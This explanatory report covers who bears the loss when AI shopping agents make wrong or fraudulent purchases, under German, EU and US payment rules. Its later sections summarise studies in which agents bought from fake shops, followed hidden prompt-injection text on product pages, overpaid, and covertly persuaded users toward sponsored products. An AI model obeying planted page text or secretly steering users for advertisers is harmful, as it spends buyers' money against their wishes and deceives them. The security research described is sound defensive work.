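In **Case A** (size 43 for €119), the payment was within the limit and went to a real shop, so the bank owes nothing. The buyer's remedy is the right of withdrawal against the shop. If the payment mandate covers only orders for listed products and size 43 is not on the list, the buyer could still argue that the consent never extended to this order. Whether this succeeds depends on what the buyer and the bank have agreed about the form of consent, and current card terms don't address product lists.

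**Case B, two pairs for €238.** If the bank had the €120 limit, the buyer has a good claim to the full €238. If it did not, the payment probably counts as authorised, but section 675x offers another route. It covers authorised payments that the shop starts or passes on, which includes card payments. The bank must refund the whole amount if two conditions are met:

1. The authorisation did not state the exact amount.
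2. The amount is higher than the payer could have expected, given their past spending, the terms of the contract and the circumstances.

The rule suits car hire and hotels, where the final bill may be higher than expected. A buyer who told an agent to spend up to €120 did not specify an exact amount and could hardly have expected to pay €238. The bank can object that the agent submitted an exact amount at the checkout and that the buyer is bound by it. The wording does not clearly settle this, because the legislature did not foresee a buyer consenting in October to a purchase for which software submits the exact price in December. The buyer has eight weeks from the debit to claim a refund, and the bank then has ten business days to pay or explain its refusal.

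In case A the same section is no help, since €119 is what the buyer expected to pay.

In **Case C**, the agent pays €119 to a fake shop for a pair of shoes. A payment obtained by deception is normally still authorised, and here the buyer wanted to pay this amount for these shoes and the money reached the intended account, even though the fraudster deceived the agent and perhaps the buyer too. If the shop keeps the card details and charges another €600 the following week, that second payment is unauthorised and the bank must refund it.

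It is less clear who bears the loss when an attacker takes control of the agent itself. If a criminal logs in to the buyer's account and orders a laptop, the payment is unauthorised because the instruction came from the criminal. But if hidden text on a web page causes the agent to buy the laptop, the buyer's own software placed the order with the permission it had, and the bank's records may look identical in both cases.

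If the agent pays by SEPA direct debit, which German shops and utilities use to collect money from bank accounts, the payment method matters more than these distinctions. Consumers can reverse an authorised direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason. They still owe the shop whatever the contract requires, but a fake shop is unlikely to sue for the money.

### Why authentication fits badly with an absent buyer

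Since 2019, EU law has generally required strong customer authentication for online payments, which means the buyer confirms with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The confirmation must also show the amount and the payee, and the resulting code is valid only for that amount and payee. If a criminal changes €119 to €1,190 or replaces the shop's name, the code fails.

This works well when a person is holding the phone. But when a buyer tells an agent to wait for a price to drop, the final amount is not yet known, and often neither is the shop. *Agentic checkout beyond the hype*, by the consultancy Reply, calls the mandate for such purchases the industry's hardest problem. Under its interpretation of the European rules, an autonomous purchase needs either a specific amount and payee or a mandate that the buyer authorised beforehand.

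The simplest solution is to ask the buyer to approve each payment. The agent finds the shoes, the bank sends a notification, and the buyer confirms €119 to Shop 1 with a fingerprint. Biometric Update's *Identity sector moves to close trust gap in agentic commerce* reports that banks in several European countries have completed controlled live purchases by agents with passkeys, which are login credentials stored on a device. ING took part in one test with Mastercard and the payment company Worldline. But the trials show only that agents can work within the present rules when a person authenticates, and a buyer who is asleep when the price falls can't do that and will miss the offer.

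Without a fresh confirmation, the payment has to fit an exemption or fall outside the requirement.

| Route | Condition | Would it cover the shoes at €119? |
|---|---|---|
| Small payments | At most €30, with a cap on the total or the number since the last confirmation | No |
| Low risk | The payment company's fraud rate is low enough for the amount | Possibly |
| Trusted payees | The buyer has put the shop on a list kept by the bank | Yes, for a listed shop |
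| Recurring payments | The same amount to the same payee each time | No |
| Payment started by the shop | The buyer has confirmed a mandate for that shop | Possibly, for a named shop |

Purchases made by an agent may not qualify for the low-risk exemption. For card payments between €100 and €250, the company's fraud rate may not exceed 0.06%, and it must check each payment for abnormal behaviour, unusual devices or software, and odd locations. An agent that shops from a server in another country at 3 a.m. shows several of these signs. The bank may also require authentication even when an exemption applies, so buyers cannot rely on an exemption.

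Payments that the shop starts under an earlier mandate are the closest match for a conditional purchase. With a subscription, for example, the customer confirms once, and the company later charges the card without asking again. If a feature like Amazon's Auto-Buy came to Germany, it could use the same model for goods Amazon sells itself, because the customer knows the payee from the start. An agent that searches the whole web can't get a mandate for a shop it has not yet found. It is also debatable whether the shop starts the payment when the buyer's agent has just pressed the order button.

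Looser authentication has an advantage for the buyer. If the bank did not ask for strong customer authentication, which requires two factors, the buyer pays nothing toward an unauthorised payment unless they committed fraud. The bank can recover the money from the shop or the shop's payment company if either did not accept it. Banks and shops therefore have good reason to demand a confirmation even when the law lets them skip it.

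IXOPAY's *What the payments industry is telling us about trust in agentic commerce*, a blog post from a payment software vendor, warns that an agent's purchase without a clear authentication event resembles a higher-risk payment started by the merchant, so the risk falls on the merchant by default. IXOPAY sells services to merchants and may benefit from their concern, but its explanation is consistent with how card networks usually assign fraud losses. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that the 100 senior finance and risk staff surveyed at British online retailers believe agents are already buying on their sites, and it calls liability an unresolved question.

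On 1 September, EMVCo (2026), which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, released a draft framework for showing that a consumer has delegated a purchase to an agent. The draft focuses on purchases where the consumer's intent has to be managed over time, which current authentication handles worst. EMVCo took comments until the end of September and describes the draft as a basis for possible specifications, so banks can't yet rely on it.

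### What the EU's new payment rules would change

The EU is replacing its payment rules with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in Germany in place of much of the law described above. The Commission proposed it in 2023, and the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025. Because the regulation has a transition period of more than a year, the BGB still governs an order placed in December 2026.

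The agreement is mainly about fraud. Banks will have to refund customers deceived by a criminal posing as their bank, provided the customers report it to the police. According to Parliament's announcement of the deal, a payment that a fraudster starts or alters will count as unauthorised. That could help a buyer if an attacker takes over their agent, although people could still dispute who "started" the payment if the attacker only planted text on a page. Online platforms may also have to compensate banks if they knew of fraudulent content and left it up.

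None of this gives the buyer a refund for the size 43 shoes, or for a fake shop that posed as a shoe seller and not as a bank. Another part of the Commission's proposal, more relevant to agents, would have given consumers eight weeks to reclaim any payment started by the payee without giving a reason, as they already can with direct debits. Under such a rule, the outcome would depend on who the law treated as having started the agent's payment. The buyer could get the money back on request if it was the shop, but if it was the agent acting for the buyer, the old distinction between authorised and unauthorised payments would apply.

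The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, drafted the current authentication standards before anyone sold shopping agents to consumers. It wrote its guidance on payments started by merchants with subscriptions and similar arrangements in mind. Under the Commission's proposal, the EBA would draft new standards, which would be the natural place to specify whether a confirmed list of shops and a maximum price are enough.

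### Chargebacks

In case C, the buyer's best chance is often a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment under the card network's rules. The buyer complains to the bank that issued the card. If the complaint fits one of the network's reasons, the bank reclaims the money from the shop's bank, though the shop can contest the chargeback. Besides a lack of authorisation, the reasons include goods that never arrived, goods that differ from the description, and promised refunds that the shop did not pay.

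A buyer cheated by the fake shop can dispute the charge on the ground that the goods never arrived. The buyer generally has about 120 days to do so, counted in most such cases from the expected delivery date. The chargeback may still fail if the fraudster sends a worthless parcel and uses the tracking number as proof of delivery.

The buyer has no good reason to dispute the payment for either the size 43 shoes or the two pairs, because in both cases the shop described the shoes correctly and delivered what was ordered. But if the buyer returns the shoes in time and the shop keeps the money, the missing refund is a reason to dispute the payment.

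A chargeback is weaker than a statutory refund because the card network's rules bind banks and merchants, and a German cardholder can't normally sue the network for breaking them. Ordinary bank transfers have no comparable procedure. An agent that picks the payment method can therefore determine, without anyone noticing, how well the buyer is protected.

### The warning from six banks

Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank raised this concern in a set of principles for agentic commerce published on 22 September 2026. According to *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, the banks say their customers are enthusiastic, but that the technology is advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protection.

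The banks write that their customers worry an agent may buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to fraud, and "are not sure whether they will be protected". In particular, the banks warn that agents may ask customers for their card details and type them straight into websites, and may steer people toward payment methods with weaker protection.

The banks want to discuss several proposals with policymakers:

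- Companies disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction.
- It becomes clearer how agents reach their decisions.
- Customer data gets better safeguards.
- Consumers and merchants can choose freely among services, and the systems work with each other.

PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that banks want a record an auditor could follow, covering what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after the payment.

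Such a record would help an honest buyer in case B, because the bank could see the €120 limit. It would help the bank just as much in case A, by confirming that the payment was within the limit. The published demands are about disclosure and evidence, and Reuters mentions no offer by the banks to cover an agent's mistakes. The concern about weaker payment methods is reasonable, but it also suits card issuers, which would lose business if agents paid in other ways.

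Banks are not leading on agentic commerce either. Pizzolato (2026) notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that fintechs and payment companies are already moving ahead with the technology. If their standards spread first, banks will have to work with whatever data those standards provide.

Others in the industry disagree about what is missing. GLEIF, the foundation behind a global system of identity codes for companies, argues in *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) that agents do not fundamentally challenge existing legal principles, and that the harder questions are about how to control them. UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, asks regulators and industry to clarify how liability rules apply when agents act for consumers, and to consider the responsibility of the technology companies. For German buyers, GLEIF is right about case A, which existing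 law resolves easily, though not in the buyer's favour. Case B supports UK Finance, because even with a full record the parties could argue about whose consent counted.

### How American rules compare

The same distinction applies to American buyers, with the added difficulty that they usually have no legal right to return the goods. According to *Your AI can shop for you*, by the Salt Lake City broadcaster KSL, federal rules let consumers challenge unauthorised card charges and certain billing errors, but if they authorised the agent and it misunderstood them, they may have to pay the charge.

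#### Debit and credit cards

The rules for debit cards are stricter. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a customer's loss from unauthorised transfers to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of it, and to $500 if they report it later. If they don't report an unauthorised payment within 60 days of the statement that shows it, their loss from further transfers has no limit.

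These limits may not protect someone who has given an agent the means to pay. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), which represents large American retail banks, also warns of this. The limits have an exception for customers who hand their card to another person. That makes sense when someone borrows a card to buy milk and buys a games console instead, but if the exception applied to software, the buyer in case B would have to pay the whole bill. A buyer could argue that a program is not a "person", but the bank could reply that the company running it is.

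Credit cards offer more protection. Federal law caps the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50 and also treats some problems with the purchase as billing errors, including goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed. To dispute a billing error, the cardholder must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge.

| The shoe order in the US | Debit card | Credit card |
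|---|---|---|
| Case A: wrong size | No refund by law | No refund by law, as the shop delivered what the agent ordered |
| Case B: two pairs | Probably no refund, as the buyer gave the agent the card | Probably no refund, as the agent appeared to have authority |
| Case C: fake shop sends nothing | Chargeback under the network's rules | Billing error under federal law |

#### Who should pay for an agent that goes too far?

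The difference between the cards also came up in November 2026 at the annual conference of The Clearing House, which runs payment systems for large US banks. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that the panel discussed how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated to an agent. A shopping task could also give the agent access to more of a bank account than the purchase needs.

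A New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This is one official's opinion, not the law, but such a rule would settle case B in the buyer's favour without making the bank pay for something it could not see. It would help buyers less if their instructions were vague.

Congress has only begun to ask who bears the loss. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, questioned in June whether there was enough legal certainty for a payment that goes "off the rails" because of an agent.

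#### The American Express cover

A card company can also promise more than the law requires. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published on 12 November 2026, says American Express is the only credit card provider that currently protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. For other cards, it cites Aaron Painter, who runs the identity verification company Nametag, as saying that banks hold customers responsible for a purchase once those customers have authorised an AI to act.

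American Express is well placed to make such an offer. It describes itself as a closed-loop network in a statement published by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. In a closed-loop network, the same company typically deals with both the cardholder and the merchant, so it can cover the loss from a mistake or negotiate with the merchant without involving a second bank. American Express also has its own developer kit for agent purchases, which could help it determine what an agent was supposed to do.

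Kiplinger doesn't give the conditions for the cover, and its value depends on them. If it applies only to agents that American Express has approved, a buyer who gives the card number to another chatbot would not be covered. If it requires proof of the original instruction, many vague requests would not qualify. Before relying on the cover, a cardholder should also check whether it applies in their country, how much it pays, and whether it includes fraud by the seller or only mistakes by the agent.

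## Can a fake shop or a manipulated page make an agent buy?

Both can, at least in tests. In studies from 2026, shopping agents fell for obviously fake offers and changed their purchases because of text an attacker had placed on a page. The results depend heavily on the model, and one never fell for a fake deal that others regularly bought. There is much less evidence that real buyers have lost money this way.

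An agent that pays €119 to a criminal for running shoes (case C) may have failed in one of three ways:

- **It trusted a fraudulent shop.** The agent found a copy of a well-known shop and ordered there. Nobody tampered with the agent, which misjudged the seller as a person might have done.
- **It followed a hidden instruction.** This is prompt injection. The instruction can sit in a product description, a customer review or an email, so the shop whose page contains it may be perfectly honest.
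- **Someone else took control.** A criminal with a stolen password or access token gave the agent new orders, or used the buyer's shop account directly.

Hogan Lovells' *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers* also distinguishes manipulated agents from compromised ones. When a page manipulates an agent, the agent makes the wrong purchase using the correct account and a valid access token. A fraud check that looks for stolen credentials will find nothing, and the buyer will find it harder to get a refund from the bank.

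The security company Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retail brands. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 responses, or roughly 50. A buyer who types a password into one of those pages may lose control of the account and any agent connected to it.

### How well do agents recognise fake shops?

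AI has made fake shops cheap to build. McCarty Carino (2026), a reporter for the radio programme Marketplace, cites Netcraft's 2025 count of 100,000 AI-generated websites impersonating almost 200 brands. Just before Black Friday 2026, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* warned that agents often can't tell such copies from real shops.

To test how often chatbots show shoppers these sites, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands, whether the brands shipped internationally and what their regional websites were. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The sites included impersonations of real retailers, revived sites of defunct ones and sellers of knockoffs.

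Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% showed it without comment and 9% warned against it. Answers about small brands were worse than those about large ones, and questions about regional websites were especially likely to produce a bad answer. Asking for the German shop of a little-known running brand is therefore relatively risky.

Podqi tested shopping advice, so a person still had to visit the site and pay. Sometimes the advice includes a useful warning. F-Secure, which sells security software, gave ChatGPT a description of a sweater from a fraudulent advertisement. ChatGPT found the shop and repeated its claims that the price had fallen from $199 to $59.99 and that six were left. It also mentioned negative reviews and recommended paying by credit card, which would have made a chargeback possible. An agent with permission to buy might have ordered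 the sweater before anyone read the reviews.

Providers can remove fake shops once someone reports them. In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver found cloned retail sites in ChatGPT's answers, and a spokesperson said the sites had since been removed from ChatGPT's index, according to TechSpot's *PSA*. Removal protects later shoppers from those sites, but a fraudster can put up another copy within hours.

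In the test closest to case C, Manic (2026, *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*) sent nine models Christmas shopping 6,156 times and let them make the purchases. They bought a deal designed to be obviously fake in 37% of the runs, and only Claude Opus never did. If each model made the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time. A more convincing fake might have fooled them more often.

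In 2025, the security company Guardio got Perplexity's Comet browser to buy a watch from a fake Walmart shop. The same year, Microsoft's agents fell for scams in a simulated marketplace. The OECD did not class the simulated scams as an incident because they harmed nobody (*Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities*, 2025).

### Why a web page can give an agent orders

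An ordinary shop program displays a product description as data and never runs it as a command. A language model, however, receives the provider's rules, the buyer's request and the web page's text as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Prompt Engineering meistern's *Band 09 Sicherheit und Ethik*, a German handbook, compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack that smuggles commands into a database through an input field, but describes prompt injection as much harder to prevent. Programmers can send a database its commands and data separately. With a language model, they mostly have to train it to give some text more weight than other text, which makes mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

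The agent can't ignore what pages say, either. In an example from *SecPO* (2026), a study of training against prompt injection, a user asks an agent to check the rating of running shoes bought that day and, if it is below 4.0, to buy a different pair for no more than $100. The agent finds a rating of 3.2, searches again and buys a pair rated 4.4 for $80.49. Everything that changed its plan came from the shop's data. A safe agent has to let a rating of 3.2 affect the purchase while refusing a command that appears in the same place.

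The model in this example, Qwen3.6-27B, completed 43 of 60 harmless tasks both with and without the added training. The training also substantially reduced the success of strong attacks that the model had not seen before. Training can therefore make a model safer without making it useless for shopping.

### How often do hidden instructions work?

Published success rates can look contradictory, mainly because researchers give the attacker different numbers of attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows how large the effect is. It tested seven agents on 1,024 browsing tasks, first with a fixed attack and then with one revised in response to the agent's behaviour, over up to 64 attempts per task. The table below shows five of the seven results. The last column covers only attacks meant to make the agent change something in an application, which is closer to placing an order than giving a false answer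 is.

| Model | Fixed attack | Revised attacks, all goals | Revised attacks, changing something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

Fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 less than 1% of the time, but a persistent attacker given 64 attempts succeeded in almost two thirds of the tasks. A provider that tested only fixed attacks could truthfully report the lower rate. A fraudster can make that many attempts in private against the same model and publish only the version that works. However, the researchers tailored their attempts to each task, while a fraudster doesn't know each buyer's exact request. The true risk for a shopper is probably between the first and last columns. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

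The same German handbook cites an Anthropic test in which a single attack attempt on an agent that operates a screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. It also cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that skilled attackers get past the best-defended models about half the time when given ten attempts. Neither figure measures purchases, and the tests differ in tasks and safeguards, so a buyer can't use them to rank shopping agents.

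A successful attack may also be hard for the buyer to notice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that included a shopping assistant. Contestants scored only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tests agents on real-world websites and counts an attack as successful if the agent buys the specific product the attacker wanted. It doesn't automatically count such a purchase as a failed task, since the agent did buy something. The buyer may see only a normal order confirmation.

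Manipulated pages can also make an agent overpay. In one run from *AgentLAB* (2026), the agent had seen a price of $13.71 but spent $49.99 after visiting manipulated search results and product pages. In the same experiment, agents chose close to the cheapest option on clean pages and options two to three times as expensive on manipulated ones. Some of this manipulation resembles ordinary sales talk, but lawful persuasion of agents is a separate issue.

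### Tests on agents that use AP2

The limits in AP2's mandates are meant to contain the damage a manipulated agent can do, not to stop the manipulation. Preventing prompt injection is "infeasible", according to the protocol's security document.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) was the first published attempt to attack an AP2 shopping agent with prompt injection. It showed that malicious text could change the agent's product rankings and expose user data. The experiment was small, with ten trials of one task (buying basketball shoes) on one Gemini model.

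Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, went much further, with 1,544 test scenarios. They first used the inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents run on by default, and measured three outcomes:

- In 90% of trials, the agent looked up another user's payment methods. What leaked were labels such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not full card numbers.
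- In 56%, it assembled a cart that passed every signature check but didn't match what the user had been shown.
- In 73.3%, it switched from a cheaper product to a more expensive one because of a single factual claim in the listing.

The last result is the most difficult for buyers because the listing contains no command that a well-trained model could refuse. Suppose two suitable pairs of running shoes cost €89 and €119. If a seller's claim leads the agent to choose the more expensive pair, the order is still within the €120 limit and all the signatures are valid. This attack worked on all seventeen Google models that Louck and colleagues tried, and on Google's consumer assistant. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one of the two models from other companies, so better resistance is possible. But a model's maker, price and general ability didn't predict its resistance, so buyers can't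 tell from the outside which agent is safe.

The sample agents also use AP2's protections unevenly. The agent for buyers who are away sets a maximum amount and a list of permitted payees, but the one for buyers who are present leaves the limits empty, presumably because the buyer approves the finished cart. A company that copies the second agent without adding limits relies entirely on that approval.

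*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to the current version of AP2 and rates eight of them high in at least one configuration. The researchers demonstrated attacks covering all eight on a service they built themselves, because no complete public AP2 service existed at the time. Developers can use the results to decide what to fix, but the tests don't measure how often a finished product would fail.

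### Why broad access makes the damage larger

An agent that can only read shop pages and spend €120 can lose the buyer at most €120. Each further permission gives an attacker something else to steal or another way to reach the agent, and email access does both. Strangers can write to the buyer, so a manipulated message can reach the agent even if the buyer never visits a suspicious page. The inbox also receives password resets and login codes, which an attacker can use to get into other accounts. Online storage may hold copies of passports or bank statements, and a calendar can show when nobody is at home.

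The security company Trend Micro suggests asking whether an agent can communicate with the outside world, whether it can see internal data, and whether it handles content from untrusted sources. More than one yes calls for caution, and three may indicate a security problem. Almost any buying agent meets all three conditions, because it sends orders to shops, knows the buyer's address and reads strangers' pages. Buyers can't avoid this combination entirely, but they can withhold access to their email and private files.

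Broad access is just as dangerous when a criminal takes over the user's account with the agent's provider. Hogan Lovells points out that the criminal could then reach every shop account the agent can use, including saved cards and delivery addresses.

The open-source agent OpenClaw is an extreme case. Users install it on their own computer and control it through a messenger such as WhatsApp. Depending on its permissions, it may be able to operate the whole machine. Euro Security's *Prompt injections remain the Achilles’ heel of autonomous AI agents* (June 2026) reported that researchers at the technology company Thales had compromised OpenClaw with manipulated messages containing commands that a human reader could barely see.

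### What the defences leave open

**Merchant verification** is the most direct defense against fake shops. A provider can restrict purchases to merchants it has checked, or the buyer can name two or three shops in the mandate. Neither helps if an approved seller is dishonest, or if someone posts a manipulated review on an honest shop's page. A strict list also excludes honest small shops.

**Limited permissions** reduce losses but don't prevent them. Hogan Lovells recommends limits for each device, credential, payment method and agent provider, because an attacker can otherwise spread many small purchases across them. The firm also recommends emergency switches to quickly stop a wave of fraudulent orders.

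**Separating reading from paying** defends against hidden commands. In a design called CaMeL, one part of the system reads untrusted content but cannot act. Another part plans and acts but doesn't take instructions from that content. For the running shoes, the first part might return only "size 42, €119, in stock", so a command in the product description never reaches the part that can pay. If the stock information on the page is false, though, it still gets through as an ordinary value. According to Louck and colleagues, the separation also lowers the agent's task completion rate by several percentage points.

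The three researchers propose a check designed for AP2. It compares the cart with the listing the user saw and prevents the agent from looking up another person's payment methods. In their tests, the check blocked the first two attacks without stopping any legitimate purchases. The misleading factual claim creates no discrepancy for the check to detect, so the system can only ask the buyer to confirm spending that the original request didn't cover.

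**Confirmation before payment** is the only one of these defences that might catch a cart in which everything is formally correct. It depends on how carefully buyers check, and it is weaker against a good copy of a real shop, which can fool them too. It also comes too late for some attacks, because AP2 agents look up payment methods before a cart exists, and that information can leak before there is anything to confirm.

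The BSI warns that even leading AI providers struggle to defend against instructions hidden in websites and emails, according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. The BSI's guide to these attacks recommends technical filters, secure prompt design and organisational measures, mostly tasks for companies that run AI systems. The agency is still working on security criteria for agents and advises that only IT experts use OpenClaw, according to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines*.

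The BSI podcast recommends that consumers share only the data and grant only the permissions the task needs. It also suggests using different email addresses for different accounts and having a human check the agent's work and take the last step. The guest, Benjamin Bechtloff of the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, uses a disposable phone number and email address for his own experiments and bought a separate computer for OpenClaw. Most shoppers won't go that far. He also mentions a cheaper option, a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer that limits what the agent can reach.

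### Have buyers actually lost money?

Most of the evidence still comes from tests. Fake shops have been taking money from human shoppers for years, but well-documented cases in which an agent made the payment are hard to find. Bechtloff said he had heard, from the press and social media, of people who gave an agent access to their payment methods and then received bills. These accounts are second-hand, and it is unclear from them whether a fraudster was involved or the agent bought too much. The six banks that published principles for agentic commerce in September 2026 warned of possible harm but did not report actual losses.

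The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring. Many agents still wait for the buyer's approval, so criminals have had few chances to exploit fully automatic purchases. Losses involving agents may also go unrecognised. If an agent pays a fake shop with a saved card, the bank sees a normal card payment, and the customer may report an undelivered parcel without mentioning the agent. Banks and consumer agencies will count such cases with other fraud unless they start asking whether an agent placed the order.

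## Can an agent be steered toward particular offers?

An agent can pick a poor offer even when every shop is honest and no page contains a hidden command. The provider may favour offers that earn it money, and sellers may write their listings to suit software. The model may also have biases, such as favouring whatever is at the top of the page. Researchers have produced all these effects in experiments, and some are large. Nobody has shown that a major provider secretly sells its agent's choices, but the providers reveal so little about ranking that outsiders couldn't easily tell.

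### How Google, Amazon and OpenAI earn money from shopping

Google makes most of its money from advertising, and it is connecting its ads to the new checkout. Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026) announced that buyers would soon be able to order directly from Shopping ads on YouTube and from Direct Offers, in which brands show exclusive promotions. Ads already appear in Google's AI answers, mostly for clothing and electronics, according to *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026).

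Google hasn't explained how money affects its other product suggestions. Rijo points out that the October launch of Universal Cart left open what merchants pay or agree to in order to appear, and how Google ranks offers. The cart holds only what the buyer has saved, so the ranking that matters happens earlier, when Search or Gemini suggests products. Google is giving merchants a tool that compares their "share of voice" in its AI services with that of similar brands, but it announced nothing comparable for buyers.

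Amazon has the most direct interest of the three, because it sells its own goods, charges other sellers fees and sells advertising in the same shop. Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent* reports that most of Amazon's ad revenue comes from sponsored listings in ordinary search results. Chief executive Andy Jassy has told investors that AI interfaces will also suggest products, "many of which will be organic and some of which will be sponsored". Amazon credits Rufus, the predecessor of Alexa for Shopping, with almost $12 billion in additional annualised sales, and says Rufus users are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. The 60% figure is weak evidence of steering, since people who ask detailed questions about a product may already be close to buying it.

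In November, Amazon began letting invited US customers shop by texting its Alexa for Shopping assistant. It reorders goods, tracks prices and makes purchases, but Amazon hasn't said whether the assistant's replies will contain ads, according to *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* (Rijo, 2026). A sponsored suggestion in a short message would look like any other unless Amazon labelled it.

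Some merchants also complain that Amazon offered their goods without asking, and told Modern Retail that they had never opted in to Buy for Me. Early in 2026, small US shops described orders for goods that were sold out or that they didn't sell. Amazon replied that any business could opt out by email. The feature gives buyers more choice, but a shop that doesn't know about a listing can't correct it. Amazon also decides which outside products its customers see, while blocking many outside agents from its own site.

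OpenAI shows ads below ChatGPT's answers to eligible users on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. Advertisers can pay per thousand views or per click, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). A language model infers what the user wants over several messages, runs an auction and places the ad (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). Amazon also sells ads in ChatGPT in a US pilot (Adams, *Amazon pilots ad services in ChatGPT*, 2026).

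OpenAI promised in January 2026 that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would stay separate and labelled. When it introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a small fee per sale and that the fee wouldn't affect product results. But it also said that if several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT would consider, among other things, whether each had enabled the new checkout, which could give participating shops an advantage.

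Merchants can also gain visibility without paying for an ad. ChatGPT now draws more of its shopping picks from data feeds, according to *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (Southern, 2026). A shop that can't supply such a feed may be less visible even if its shoes are cheaper.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* surveyed official documents in May 2026 and found clearly labelled ads in AI assistants, but no documented system that auctions places inside the generated text. The survey covers only what companies have chosen to publish.

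### What a chatbot can do when told to sell

Labelled ads next to an answer are familiar from search engines. A provider that told its model to promote certain products in conversation would be making a bigger change. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this on 2,012 people who regularly read e-books. Each chose a book from a real Kindle catalogue and could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so a reader who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

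| How the sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's suggestions, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

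The detection score is the average share of the books each reader named as promoted that really were promoted. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero. The five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

The labels had little effect, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was too small to rule out chance, even though readers had been warned beforehand. Readers didn't seem to regret their choices much. They kept their books at about the same rate in every group, and when the researchers revealed the promotion, only about 5% of readers in the persuasion groups switched to the dollar. A book is a mild case, since one novel may suit a reader about as well as another. The loss would be easier to see if a chatbot talked someone into a hotel room that costs €60 more.

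The experiment shows what current chatbots could do, but it isn't evidence that any provider instructs them to do it. An agent that buys on its own wouldn't need to persuade anyone, because no one would be there to refuse the purchase.

A provider could also influence which questions its assistant asks, without changing the final ranking. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this with simulated shoppers. Suppose the provider earns more on a very light running shoe. Its assistant asks how important weight is, and the buyer truthfully says "very". The assistant then recommends the light shoe without asking about cushioning, which matters more to this buyer. The recommendation follows correctly from the information the assistant has, so an auditor who looked only at the ranking would find nothing wrong.

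Users can sometimes undo the steering by asking for a comparison. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), twelve models recommended the sponsored option about half the time, but almost never after a comparison request of about thirty tokens. This did not hold for harmful sponsored products, and the method assumes the user reads the comparison before buying.

### How position changes what an agent buys

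Models also pick some offers more often than others for reasons that nobody chose. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. An agent bought one product for "a typical person" with no special requirements. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. They shuffled the positions, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels at random to measure the effect of each change separately.

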